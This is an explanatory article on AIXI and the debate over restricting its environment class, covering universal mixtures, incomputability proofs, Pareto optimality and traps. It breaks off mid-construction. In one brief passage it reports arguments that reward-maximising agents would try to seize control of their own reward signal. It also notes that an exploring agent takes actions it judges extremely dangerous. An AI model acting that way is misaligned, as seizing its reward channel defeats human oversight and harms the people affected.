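# Whether AIXI and other universal AI frameworks must be restricted to computable or polynomial-time environments

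## AIXI, environments and the ways to restrict them

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, one that acts in an initially unknown world, observes the results, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI assumes that its world could be any that a computer program can describe, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest average reward across them. No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI serves mainly as a standard for other agents and a subject for theorems.

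The dispute is over the phrase "every world that a computer program could describe". The theory's guarantees come from the breadth of that set, since the average already includes whatever computable world the agent turns out to be in. But the same breadth means that no computer can calculate the average, and that the set includes worlds nobody expects to meet. Some researchers would therefore restrict the set, for instance to worlds that run quickly or to worlds that the agent can only watch. Others answer that the guarantees would then no longer cover the worlds that were removed. A third group thinks the set is too small, because AIXI itself is not computable and so cannot appear in any of the worlds it considers.

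### The cycle of action, observation and reward

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the interaction between agent and environment as a series of cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game in which a player repeatedly guesses whether a toss of two coins will give 0, 1 or 2 heads. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If the coins are fair, the guess "1" is right half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "1". That policy is no longer best if the coins are heavily biased, and the player can discover the bias only by playing.

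An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and seen:

$$\mu(o_k r_k \mid a_1 o_1 r_1 \ldots a_{k-1} o_{k-1} r_{k-1}\, a_k)$$

The probabilities of the next observation and reward can depend on the whole history, so an event in the first cycle may determine a reward in the millionth. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assumes instead that only the latest observation and action matter. Since the rewards come from the environment, the task is part of the environment. Chess and landing an aeroplane are two environments for the same agent, whose goal in both is reward. An environment class is the set of environments that a theory treats as possible.

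An agent that knows $\mu$ can calculate the best action, however long that takes, by going through all possible futures and finding the action with the highest expected reward. The hard part is that the agent does not know $\mu$.

### Kolmogorov complexity, the universal mixture and dominance

The standard Bayesian remedy is to give each candidate environment a weight and revise the weights as evidence comes in. To choose the initial weights, Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, and they point out that intelligence tests rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people write 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

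To turn "simplest" into a number, the theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$, and $U$ is the reference machine, the universal Turing machine for which programs are written. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical string of a trillion coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine changes every string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the machines. $K$ is not computable, because whatever program we find for a string, a shorter candidate may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish.

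*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis written under Hutter, extends the complexity measure from strings to environments. A program can list all the environments in AIXI's class, and the complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes its number in the list. The size of the number would be a poor measure, because an enormous index such as $2^{1000}$ takes only a few symbols to describe, while a far smaller index with a hundred random binary digits takes about a hundred bits.

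Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The weighted sum over the whole class is the universal mixture:

$$\xi(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) := \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions})$$

A percept is an observation together with its reward. Some programs in the list stop producing output, so the probabilities they assign to percepts add up to less than one. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure. No algorithm can filter out these programs, so the mixture includes them and is also a semimeasure.

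Since no term in the sum is negative, the total is at least as large as any one term. Hence for every environment $\mu$ in the class, and for every history however long,

$$\xi \;\geq\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu$$

This property is called dominance, and most proofs about universal agents start from it. If the true environment has a complexity of 50 bits, the mixture assigns the actual history at least $2^{-50}$ times the probability that the true environment assigns it. This factor stays the same as the history grows, so the extra prediction error from initial ignorance, averaged over all cycles, tends to zero. Ray Solomonoff's bound on the total error of universal prediction follows from this inequality in a few lines.

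### AIXI's formula, read aloud

Hutter's step from prediction to action was to write down the best agent for a known environment and put $\xi$ where $\mu$ had stood. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line, for an agent that lives for $m$ cycles:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

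The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents a possible environment. For one complete history of actions and percepts, from the first cycle to the last, the rightmost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly those percepts in response to those actions. The square bracket contains the total reward in that history from the current cycle onward. The alternating sums and maximizations in front work backwards from the final cycle. At each cycle, the sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and the maximization selects the action with the highest average, until only the present choice $a_k$ is left.

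AIXI chooses the action that leads to the most total reward from now to the end, averaged over all programs that fit the history so far and assuming that it will make later choices by the same rule. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight in the average.

AIXI learns only because programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum in its formula. Every program $q$ is deterministic, but the same formula also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

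### The Legg-Hutter score

The same average can serve to grade agents. Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. The Legg-Hutter score is thus an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, the simpler ones counting for more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score. It earns a high $V$ in chess, one environment with a small weight, and next to nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which action paid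 off after which observation does better, since it picks up simple regularities almost everywhere.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter give the example of a complex environment that is easy because it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Graded alternatives to the score start from difficulty instead. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises the average that defines the score.

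### Five classes of environment

Proposals to restrict or extend AIXI's class mostly refer to one of five sets.

| Class | Condition on the environment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Observations do not depend on the agent's actions, so the task reduces to prediction | The planets crossing the sky |
| Polynomial-time | A program can simulate it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the history | An arcade game, which does a limited amount of work for each frame |
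| Computable | A program that always halts can calculate its probabilities to any wanted precision | An opponent who searches every continuation on a board that grows from game to game |
| Lower semicomputable | A program can approximate its probabilities from below, without ever reporting how close it has come | Roughly, a machine that may freeze: an onlooker cannot tell a long pause from the end |
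| Limit computable | A program's guesses settle on the right probabilities, with no warning of when | None from daily life; a world that reveals, cycle by cycle, whether each program in a list ever halts |

Starting with the second row, each class is contained in the next. Passive environments are the smallest class in the sense that they leave the agent least to do. But neither of the first two classes contains the other, because a passive process may take exponentially long to calculate and an arcade game responds to its player. Legg's second example of a passive environment, the stock market, shows that the boundary can depend on the agent. The market is passive for a small investor but not for one rich enough to move prices.

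Legg and Hutter chose the class of computable environments for their score and called it the "largest reasonable space" of environments. They considered admitting every probability rule but rejected the idea because most such rules have no finite description, no computer could test an agent in them, and they have little structure for an agent to learn. They add that requiring computability excludes less than it may seem to. A sequence of coin flips is not computable, but the rule "heads with probability one half" is, and there is no evidence that the physical universe obeys uncomputable rules.

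AIXI's own class of environments is slightly wider than the class of computable ones. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the agent as averaging over the lower semicomputable environments. This class is used because a program can list all of it and the mixture over it is also a member. Strictly speaking, then, AIXI maximises the score only if the agent and the score use the same class and the same weights, and the usual definitions do not quite match. The difference matters little to the dispute, and people on all sides speak loosely of "all computable environments".

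### What a restriction can fall on

A proposal to "restrict AIXI" may target any of four things, and many arguments go wrong because the two sides mean different ones.

A restriction may apply to the environments AIXI considers or to the weights it gives them. Legg defines the agent in the same way for any subset of the full class of environments, as the one that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that subset alone. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture for any countable class and any set of positive weights, so the class and the weights can be chosen separately. Changing only the weights can therefore change the agent a great deal, even if every environment is kept. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier proofs that AIXI never comes to act optimally under a badly chosen universal prior.

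One can also restrict the agent's own computation without further restricting the environments. Hutter's AIXI*tl* limits the agent to policies whose programs have at most $l$ bits and take at most $t$ steps per cycle, with a total computation time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. Finally, an examiner could restrict the test by scoring agents only on tasks of present or future human interest. This would not determine which environments the agents themselves should treat as possible.

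The speed prior shows how easily a change of weights can be confused with a restriction of the class. It primarily changes the weights, giving less to environments that take long to compute, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as a restriction of AIXI's hypothesis class. In another case, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, even though Google's driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. That is true, but it is hardly an objection to the class, because the driving system starts with a great deal of knowledge about roads, AIXI starts with none, and the test favors that knowledge. Genewein and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. The remark does show that a universal agent's average performance can matter little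 to someone who cares about only one environment.

### Deleting an environment

A small example shows the difference between removing an environment and giving it less weight. Suppose the class has two environments. The first tosses a fair coin in each cycle and has a 3-bit program. The second tosses a coin that always lands heads and has a 10-bit program. (These lengths are invented for illustration.) The weights are $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-10}$, so the prior odds are 128 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

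Suppose the coin lands heads seven times in a row. The fair coin gives this a probability of 1 in 128, and the other environment gives it a probability of 1. This exactly offsets the lower prior the other environment had because its program is seven bits longer, so the odds are now even. After twenty heads in a row, the odds are 8,192 to 1 in favor of the other environment.

Suppose that in each cycle the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.7 and a bet that pays 1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. It sees how the coin lands whichever it chooses. After six heads, it estimates the chance of another at two thirds and takes the sure reward. After seven, it estimates the chance at three quarters and bets from then on. If the coin always lands heads, the agent loses 0.3 in each of the first seven cycles compared with betting every time, or 2.1 in total, and loses nothing more however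 many cycles follow.

If the second environment is removed from the class, the agent is certain that the coin is fair, and its loss has no limit. After a thousand heads in a row, it still puts the chance of another at one half, takes 0.7, and has forgone 300. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the evidence, so a weight of zero stays zero. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of zero, which is harmless if the hypothesis is false and "bad if the hypothesis H is actually true".

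Reducing an environment's weight does far less damage. If the second environment is weighted as if its program had 30 bits, the agent needs to see 27 heads, instead of seven, before it changes its mind. It loses 8.1 in total and nothing after that.

Those who favour a smaller class can fairly answer that real classes have more than two members. Suppose the smaller class still contains a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, with a program of 12 bits. The agent then starts to bet after nine heads and from then on behaves exactly as it would if it knew the true environment. Removing an environment does little harm if a very similar one remains but is ruinous otherwise, and an agent using the smaller class cannot tell which case it is in.

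### Keep the class, shrink it or enlarge it

The case for keeping the full class is that Bayesian agents typically do well only if the true environment is in their class, as Leike and Hutter note, and with a class this large, that is a weak assumption. Legg adds that someone who starts with a small class and enlarges it when the evidence doesn't fit has to assign the new weights after seeing the data, and both the weights and the way the class is enlarged can bias what the agent learns. Genewein and colleagues warn that a hard limit to tasks of human interest would invalidate many of the theory's optimality guarantees, and they mention a soft, probabilistic limit as an alternative.

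The case for a smaller class of environments starts from what people want agents to do. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents AIXI as the only general and rigorous formulation of its problem, but concedes that in practice one often cares about a specific class of problems, such as finding the maximum of a function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that AIXI is incomputable and then develops a theory that assumes a finite environment. The case is strong if the smaller class contains the real environment, or one close to it, and also makes the agent's calculation feasible. Meeting the first condition does not guarantee the second, and the proposals differ most in how feasible they make the calculation.

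One argument for enlarging the class is that AIXI assumes an environment that cannot contain another AIXI. If two such agents shared a world, each would be working with a class that leaves out the true environment, so the theory's guarantees would no longer apply. Leike constructs a larger, limit computable class in which suitable agents can give positive weight to one another's behaviour, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about. Genewein and colleagues also mention in passing Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require physical laws that no Turing machine can simulate. A larger class would cover such cases, but its members would be less computable, since a program can approach them only through guesses that eventually become right, and it cannot identify when that happens.

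## AIXI over every computable environment

Hutter defined AIXI over the full class from the start, and most of the case for a smaller class consists of complaints about what that choice costs. They fit together into one argument:

1. No computer can run an agent that averages over every computable environment.
2. In so large a class, some of the theorems about AIXI's optimality hold for every agent, good or bad, and so give no reason to prefer AIXI.
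3. Nobody has needed the full class to build a working system.
4. The generality therefore costs more than it returns, and the theory should use a smaller class.

No single critic has made the whole argument, and much of it comes from people who built the theory. Hutter called incomputability the "major drawback" of AIXI. The point about empty theorems comes from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Leike wrote with Hutter. The point about working systems comes up in online debates about AI, and Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, concede that this theory is not the main driver of modern AI.

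### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter measured how incomputable AIXI is using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts functions into levels by how far they are from being computable. The bottom level contains the computable functions. The next level contains the functions that a program could compute with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever finish. Each further level needs a stronger oracle, which can determine whether machines equipped with the oracle from the level below will ever finish.

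Limit computable functions are one level above the computable ones. A user can stop a program for such a function at any time and take its current guess. Above that level, an ordinary program cannot even approximate the answer. Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, since otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research".

The universal mixture meets this standard because it is lower semicomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the agent that plans with the mixture is not lower semicomputable. Whether AIXI is limit computable depends on its lifetime, how exact its choices must be, and how the theory counts rewards in a world that may stop. In the table, an agent with an unlimited lifetime discounts later rewards so that their sum stays finite.

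| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, unlimited lifetime, original definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above, and not limit computable for some reference machines |
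| AIXI, unlimited lifetime, revised definition | At most one level above | Limit computable |

The two columns differ because of ties. Suppose a program can only approximate the values of two actions, left and right. If left is worth 0.6 and right 0.5, the estimates eventually put left ahead for good. If both are worth exactly 0.5, the estimates can keep changing order forever. The agent could then choose either action, but it cannot know that it faces a tie, because no finite run of the program can distinguish a tie from a tiny difference. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best value avoids the problem, because it can stay with its current choice until another action is clearly better. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little value.

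The other difficulty comes from environments that end. For an unlimited lifetime, Hutter's original definition of value counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter show the consequence in a world with, say, a red and a green button. The red button gives a reward of 1, and then the world ends. The green button gives a reward of 0.01, and the world continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition, the red button has a value of zero, so the agent presses the green one. That definition also makes values hard to calculate, because a program would have to determine which futures never end. Leike and Hutter's revised definition adds up rewards as they arrive, whether or not the world later ends, so the agent presses the red button. The total is also much easier to approximate, because including more future steps can only increase it.

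These results weaken the objection that AIXI is incomputable, but they don't remove it. A program can produce guesses that converge to an almost optimal AIXI, but without ever indicating how good the current guess is. How hard the exactly optimal agent is to compute is still partly open. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says only that AIXI "may be" as hard as the level above limit computable. The same paper notes that reflective AIXI, a variant whose environment class includes other such agents, has a randomised anytime algorithm, which is more than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. So adding environments does not always make the agent harder to compute.

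### Why no version of AIXI is computable

Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal reference machine. They assume that some program computes AIXI's choices and derive a contradiction.

1. Build an environment $\mu$ that runs the supposed program alongside the agent. As long as the agent does what the program would do, the reward is 0. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 in that cycle and in every later one. Since the program exists, $\mu$ is computable, so the universal mixture includes it with some positive weight $w$.
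2. Put AIXI in $\mu$. It always does what AIXI would do, so it receives 0 in every cycle.
3. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. The future reward it expects therefore falls towards 0, and at some point drops below $w$.
4. Consider a different action at that point. The environment $\mu$ has predicted every percept so far with certainty, so Bayes' rule has not reduced its weight, and AIXI still gives it a probability of at least $w$. A departure earns full reward forever in $\mu$. Its expected value is thus at least $w$, even if it earns nothing in any other environment.
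5. AIXI by definition chooses the action with the highest expected value. But the value of its choice is below $w$, and the value of departing is at least $w$. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

If $\mu$ had a 20-bit program, $w$ would be about one in a million. A chance that small is usually not worth acting on, but AIXI's alternative keeps getting worse while $w$ stays the same. The construction fails against the real AIXI because no computable environment can simulate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar construction against universal prediction programs.

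The proof depends on $\mu$ being in the class, so a restriction can make an optimal agent computable only if it removes the environments that could run the agent. An optimal agent for a class of fast environments must therefore be too slow for any of them to simulate.

A suitable restriction on the class of environments makes a near-optimal agent computable. Suppose a program can list the whole class, every environment in it is computable and never stops, and the weights are computable. Then the mixture is also a computable environment that never stops, so by the first row of the table, an agent within ε of optimal is computable. That agent may still be too slow to be practical. Leike and Hutter cite results on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model in which the world has hidden states and the agent sees only clues to them. Even with a finite horizon, deciding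 whether any policy beats a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This remains true if the agent's actions never change the hidden state.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's Legg-Hutter score. Such an agent stores AIXI's early actions in a lookup table and can do anything afterwards. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the rewards after cycle 688 are worth less than a thousandth of the total, so a table for 688 cycles is enough to come within that margin. With only two possible percepts per cycle, the table would have more than $2^{687}$ entries. The theorem guarantees that this table exists but gives no way to fill it in.

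The forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* objects to the amount of computation that the environments require, as well as the agent. Among programs of a given length that eventually halt, the longest running time grows faster than any computable function of the length. Simulating a randomly drawn environment therefore takes an absurd amount of computation on average. Natural selection produced intelligent animals with limited resources, so a limited process should be able to measure intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution selected for anything like the full Legg-Hutter score, but a weaker reason to change the score, since selection on tests that need little computation could favour abilities that also help in environments that need much more. The post suggests replacing the universal mixture with a distribution close to it that requires less computation,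 but its author was not convinced that this would be conceptually right.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter's paper claims "strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". One of those arguments is that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if no other policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu} \ge V^{\pi}_{\nu} \text{ for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}, \quad\text{and}\quad V^{\tilde\pi}_{\rho} > V^{\pi}_{\rho} \text{ for at least one } \rho \in \mathcal{M}.$$

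Any agent that outperforms $\pi$ in one environment must do worse than $\pi$ in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* presents this property as a merit that AIXI keeps despite being incomputable.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in one. This includes the policy of always pressing the left button, whatever the agent observes. Any policy that did better in some environment would have to differ from it, so after some history the first policy presses left and the other presses right. Some computable environment reproduces that history's observations and rewards whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is left and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it is not at least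 as good in all of them.

The paper calls such constructions "buddy environments", and every policy has them. They are computable even if the policy is not, because each one needs only a finite history and a single action. Leike later showed that the result depends only on the computable environments that never stop, not on the odder ones in AIXI's class.

A buddy environment plays back a fixed recording and then repeats one of two rewards, so it is a POMDP with finitely many states. Both papers conclude that Pareto optimality is empty in smaller classes too. Limiting running time would not help, because buddy environments run about as fast as any environment can. The complaint about empty theorems is therefore correct, but it does not support the proposal to keep only fast environments.

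Hutter treated Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. It is still necessary, but every agent is now known to meet it. He also proposed a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which requires the highest weighted average reward. AIXI meets this condition by construction, but only under its own weights. For any version of AIXI, one can construct an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action matches AIXI's, and full reward forever otherwise. A mixture that gives this environment nearly all the weight and divides the remainder among the rest of the class is still universal, but AIXI scores almost nothing under it.

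Other standards of optimality are no more successful. An agent cannot be optimal for the true environment without knowing it in advance. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent can eventually match the best possible performance in every computable environment. A weaker standard requires an agent to match it only on average over time. AIXI fails this standard, but Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration, meets it across the full class and for every reference machine. To do so, BayesExp takes actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* concludes that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine, and that it is a "relative theory of intelligence".

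AIXI is still guaranteed, under every universal mixture, that its estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the truth. It learns to predict the parts of the world it sees, but it may never try an action that would have earned more reward. A strong guarantee returns if the environments are restricted to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always find its way back from any state, provided that the agent also plans further and further ahead over time. This restriction limits how much lasting damage an action can do (the next section covers traps), and has little to do with how long the environment takes to compute.

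### The record of working systems

In an online exchange about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studied AI safety partly through idealised agents, a critic argued that AIXI had been of no use in building real AI. A defender answered that unlimited computing power makes the problem simpler, and that people who cannot solve the simple version have no hope of solving the real one. The critic replied that this assumes real systems are cut-down versions of infinite ones, which the best existing systems are not. The critic added that it would be embarrassing if someone with a dangerous AI asked the experts for safety features and learned that the features worked only on infinite machines. The defender thought it very unlikely that AIXI could teach researchers nothing, and cited arguments that reward-maximising agents of this kind would try to seize control of their own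 reward signal. The critic ended by saying that research can have some value and still not be the best use of effort.

The critic also said AIXI shows that intelligence is easy with infinite resources. Hutter's paper has a good answer. Unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial, he writes, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody had defined those problems precisely enough for a computer to start. AIXI supplies a definition, and nobody could say that the rest was a matter of computing power until someone had written it down.

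The critic is right about the record. Engineers built today's strongest systems by training large models on a lot of data, and Genewein and colleagues admit that practical, scalable algorithms for AIXI remain "elusive". They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. The comparison is a little too favorable to AIXI, since an engineer can calculate the thermodynamic limit for an engine but nobody can calculate AIXI's score. They also suggest that training a model to predict text approximates universal prediction with limited resources, but say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

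However, this record is a poor argument for a smaller class of environments, because nobody derived today's strongest systems from a restricted version of AIXI either. It shows that people can build strong systems without the theory, but it doesn't settle which environments the theory should cover.

### Hard and soft restrictions

Genewein and colleagues' warning about lost guarantees applies to a hard restriction, which removes some tasks, rather than a soft one, which keeps every task but makes some less probable. They add that restricting the agent's own class would introduce strong assumptions, if only implicitly.

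A specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but Genewein and colleagues argue that, given the same training data, AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows towards all computable tasks. A hard restriction on environments gives up this guarantee, because the set might stop growing before AIXI overtakes the specialised method.

Changing the reference machine is one way to make a soft restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new machine has built-in routines for three-dimensional space and solid objects. A kitchen that takes a 5,000-bit program on a plain machine might take 500 bits on this one, so its weight rises enormously. If a 1,000-bit program can translate the plain machine's programs for the new one, no environment's shortest program grows by more than 1,000 bits. Dominance still holds for every environment, with a smaller constant. An agent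 in a world unlike any kitchen may make more prediction errors, but the bound on their total rises by a fixed amount, however long the agent lives.

Theorists often dismiss the choice of reference machine because its effect disappears in the limit. Genewein and colleagues think the choice may matter in practice. They suggest getting the same effect from data by collecting as much as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it.

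A soft restriction does not make AIXI computable, though, because Leike and Hutter's proof applies to every universal reference machine. It also does not ensure that the agent acts well, since a badly chosen machine can keep every environment and still leave AIXI too pessimistic to explore. The soft version is the better choice for preserving the guarantees about prediction, but it does not help someone who wants an agent that runs.

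### If physics is computable

The most direct defence of using the full class of computable environments is that it contains the real world. Genewein and colleagues assume that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process with finite resources, a conjecture that is widely, though not universally, accepted. If so, the class includes every environment that could physically exist, including worlds whose rules seem to change over time and worlds with people in them, which many standard models in reinforcement learning exclude. A designer who uses the full class does not have to guess which features of the world matter.

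The assumption that physics is computable seems reasonable, but it implies only that the class of all computable environments is large enough to contain the real world. A smaller class that contained the real world would do as well. Someone who favours polynomial-time environments can accept the assumption and add that physics is computable in polynomial time. This stronger claim could be false, but it is a specific claim about physics that a designer would have to defend, and adopting it might make the agent computable.

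Incomputability is therefore the only one of the three complaints against the full class that gives a reason to remove slow environments. It requires a hard restriction, which is difficult to satisfy because the class must exclude every environment that could simulate the agent but still contain the world the agent will act in, or something very close to it.

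## Passive environments, where actions change nothing

Another way to shrink AIXI's class of environments is to include only passive ones, without limiting their running time. In a passive environment, the agent's actions do not affect its observations, so it can only predict them. This restriction allows the strongest guarantee in the theory, but it does not make the ideal agent computable, because the class still contains computations of any length.

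A passive environment may still reward the agent for its actions. Legg gives the example of an agent that has to name the successive digits of π. Its guesses affect its reward but not the digits. A correct guess earns 1, and a wrong one earns less the further off it is, so guessing 4 when the digit is 1 earns two thirds.

### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose an unknown source produces bits according to a computable probability rule $\mu$, and a predictor uses the universal mixture $\xi$ instead. At step $t$, take the difference between the probability that $\xi$ gives to a 0 as the next bit and the true probability under $\mu$. Square it, average over the strings that $\mu$ might have produced so far, and call the result $S_t$. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these errors have a finite sum:

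$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \;\leq\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The proof has two steps. The first is a general inequality that holds for any predictor, with $x$ running over all strings of $n$ bits:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x} \mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

The logarithm turns the ratio for a whole string into a sum with one term per bit, and each term is, on average, at least twice the squared error at that bit. The second step uses dominance. Since $\xi(x) \geq 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, the ratio is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$, so its logarithm, and therefore the average of its logarithm, is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Halving this gives the bound on the total expected squared error, which holds for sequences of any length because it doesn't depend on $n$.

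For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 34.7, however long the sequence is. Predicting one half when the next bit is certain gives a squared error of 0.25, so on average the predictor can be that far off in at most 139 cycles. Over a million bits, the expected mean squared error per bit is below 0.00004.

Changing the reference machine adds only a constant to the bound. If a 200-bit program translates from the old machine to the new one, the source has a complexity of at most 300 bits on the new machine, and the bound rises from 35 to 104. The extra 69 is negligible for a long enough sequence, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that the constant can matter a great deal for a short one. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the part we want to predict, the theory does not rule out an error on every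 bit of that part.

In a passive environment, the agent receives the same information whatever it does, and a mistake causes no loss after the cycle in which it occurs. The guarantee relies on both facts, and either can fail when actions affect the environment.

### When the agent has to search

Legg uses a room with $N$ buttons to show how much slower learning becomes when an agent can learn about a button only by trying it. One button gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses it, the others give nothing, and no press does any damage. With about a million buttons, it takes 20 bits to specify the right one. Solomonoff's bound for a passive source of 20 bits is about 7, but in the room no agent without advance information can average fewer than about half a million wrong presses. For $K$ bits, the number of wrong presses grows in proportion to $2^{K}$, rather than $K$ as in Solomonoff's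 bound.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme that takes AIXI as its starting point, describes a version in which the agent must enter a password one bit at a time, and a wrong password sends it back to the beginning. For a 20-bit password, the search takes about ten million cycles on average. The search time doubles with every added bit, while the complexity of the environment and the number of steps between its states grow only in proportion to the password's length, so these two quantities don't give a useful limit on the agent's regret.

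These environments are slow to learn, but a patient agent does learn them in the end.

### Two traps

Patience is no help if the first mistake is permanent. Take two environments and two actions, an example that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also uses. In the first environment, action A leads to a state that pays 1 in every cycle forever, and action B to a state that pays 0 forever. In the second environment, A leads to the 0 and B to the 1. (The rewards of 1 and 0 are for illustration.)

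A policy that chooses A with probability $p$ has an expected loss over $m$ cycles of $(1-p)m$ in the first environment and $pm$ in the second. These losses add up to $m$, so one of them is at least $m/2$, or 500 over a thousand cycles. A class that contains both environments therefore has no useful regret bound. If the agent could choose again in every cycle, it would know after one cycle which environment it was in and would lose at most 1 in total.

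Hutter gave the same example with two unmarked doors, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. Legg comments that the example doesn't show a design flaw in AIXI, since no agent could open the right door in both worlds without advance information. That is correct, but AIXI's choice still depends entirely on its prior weights. If the first environment has a program one bit shorter than the second, AIXI chooses A, and on another reference machine it might choose B. In prediction, one bit of complexity adds 0.35 to the bound on total squared error, but here it can determine whether AIXI gets all of the reward or none.

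### Dogmatic priors

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how far this dependence on the prior can go. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct a universal mixture, called a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than a small reward from doing so.

1. Choose a policy, say "always press the left button", and a small threshold, say 0.01 on a scale where the highest possible value is 1.
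2. Build an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent presses left. Once the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture, $\xi' = 0.5\,\nu + 0.005\,\xi$. Every environment still has a positive weight in it, so it is still universal.
4. Let the agent press left for a while. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them at 100 to 1.
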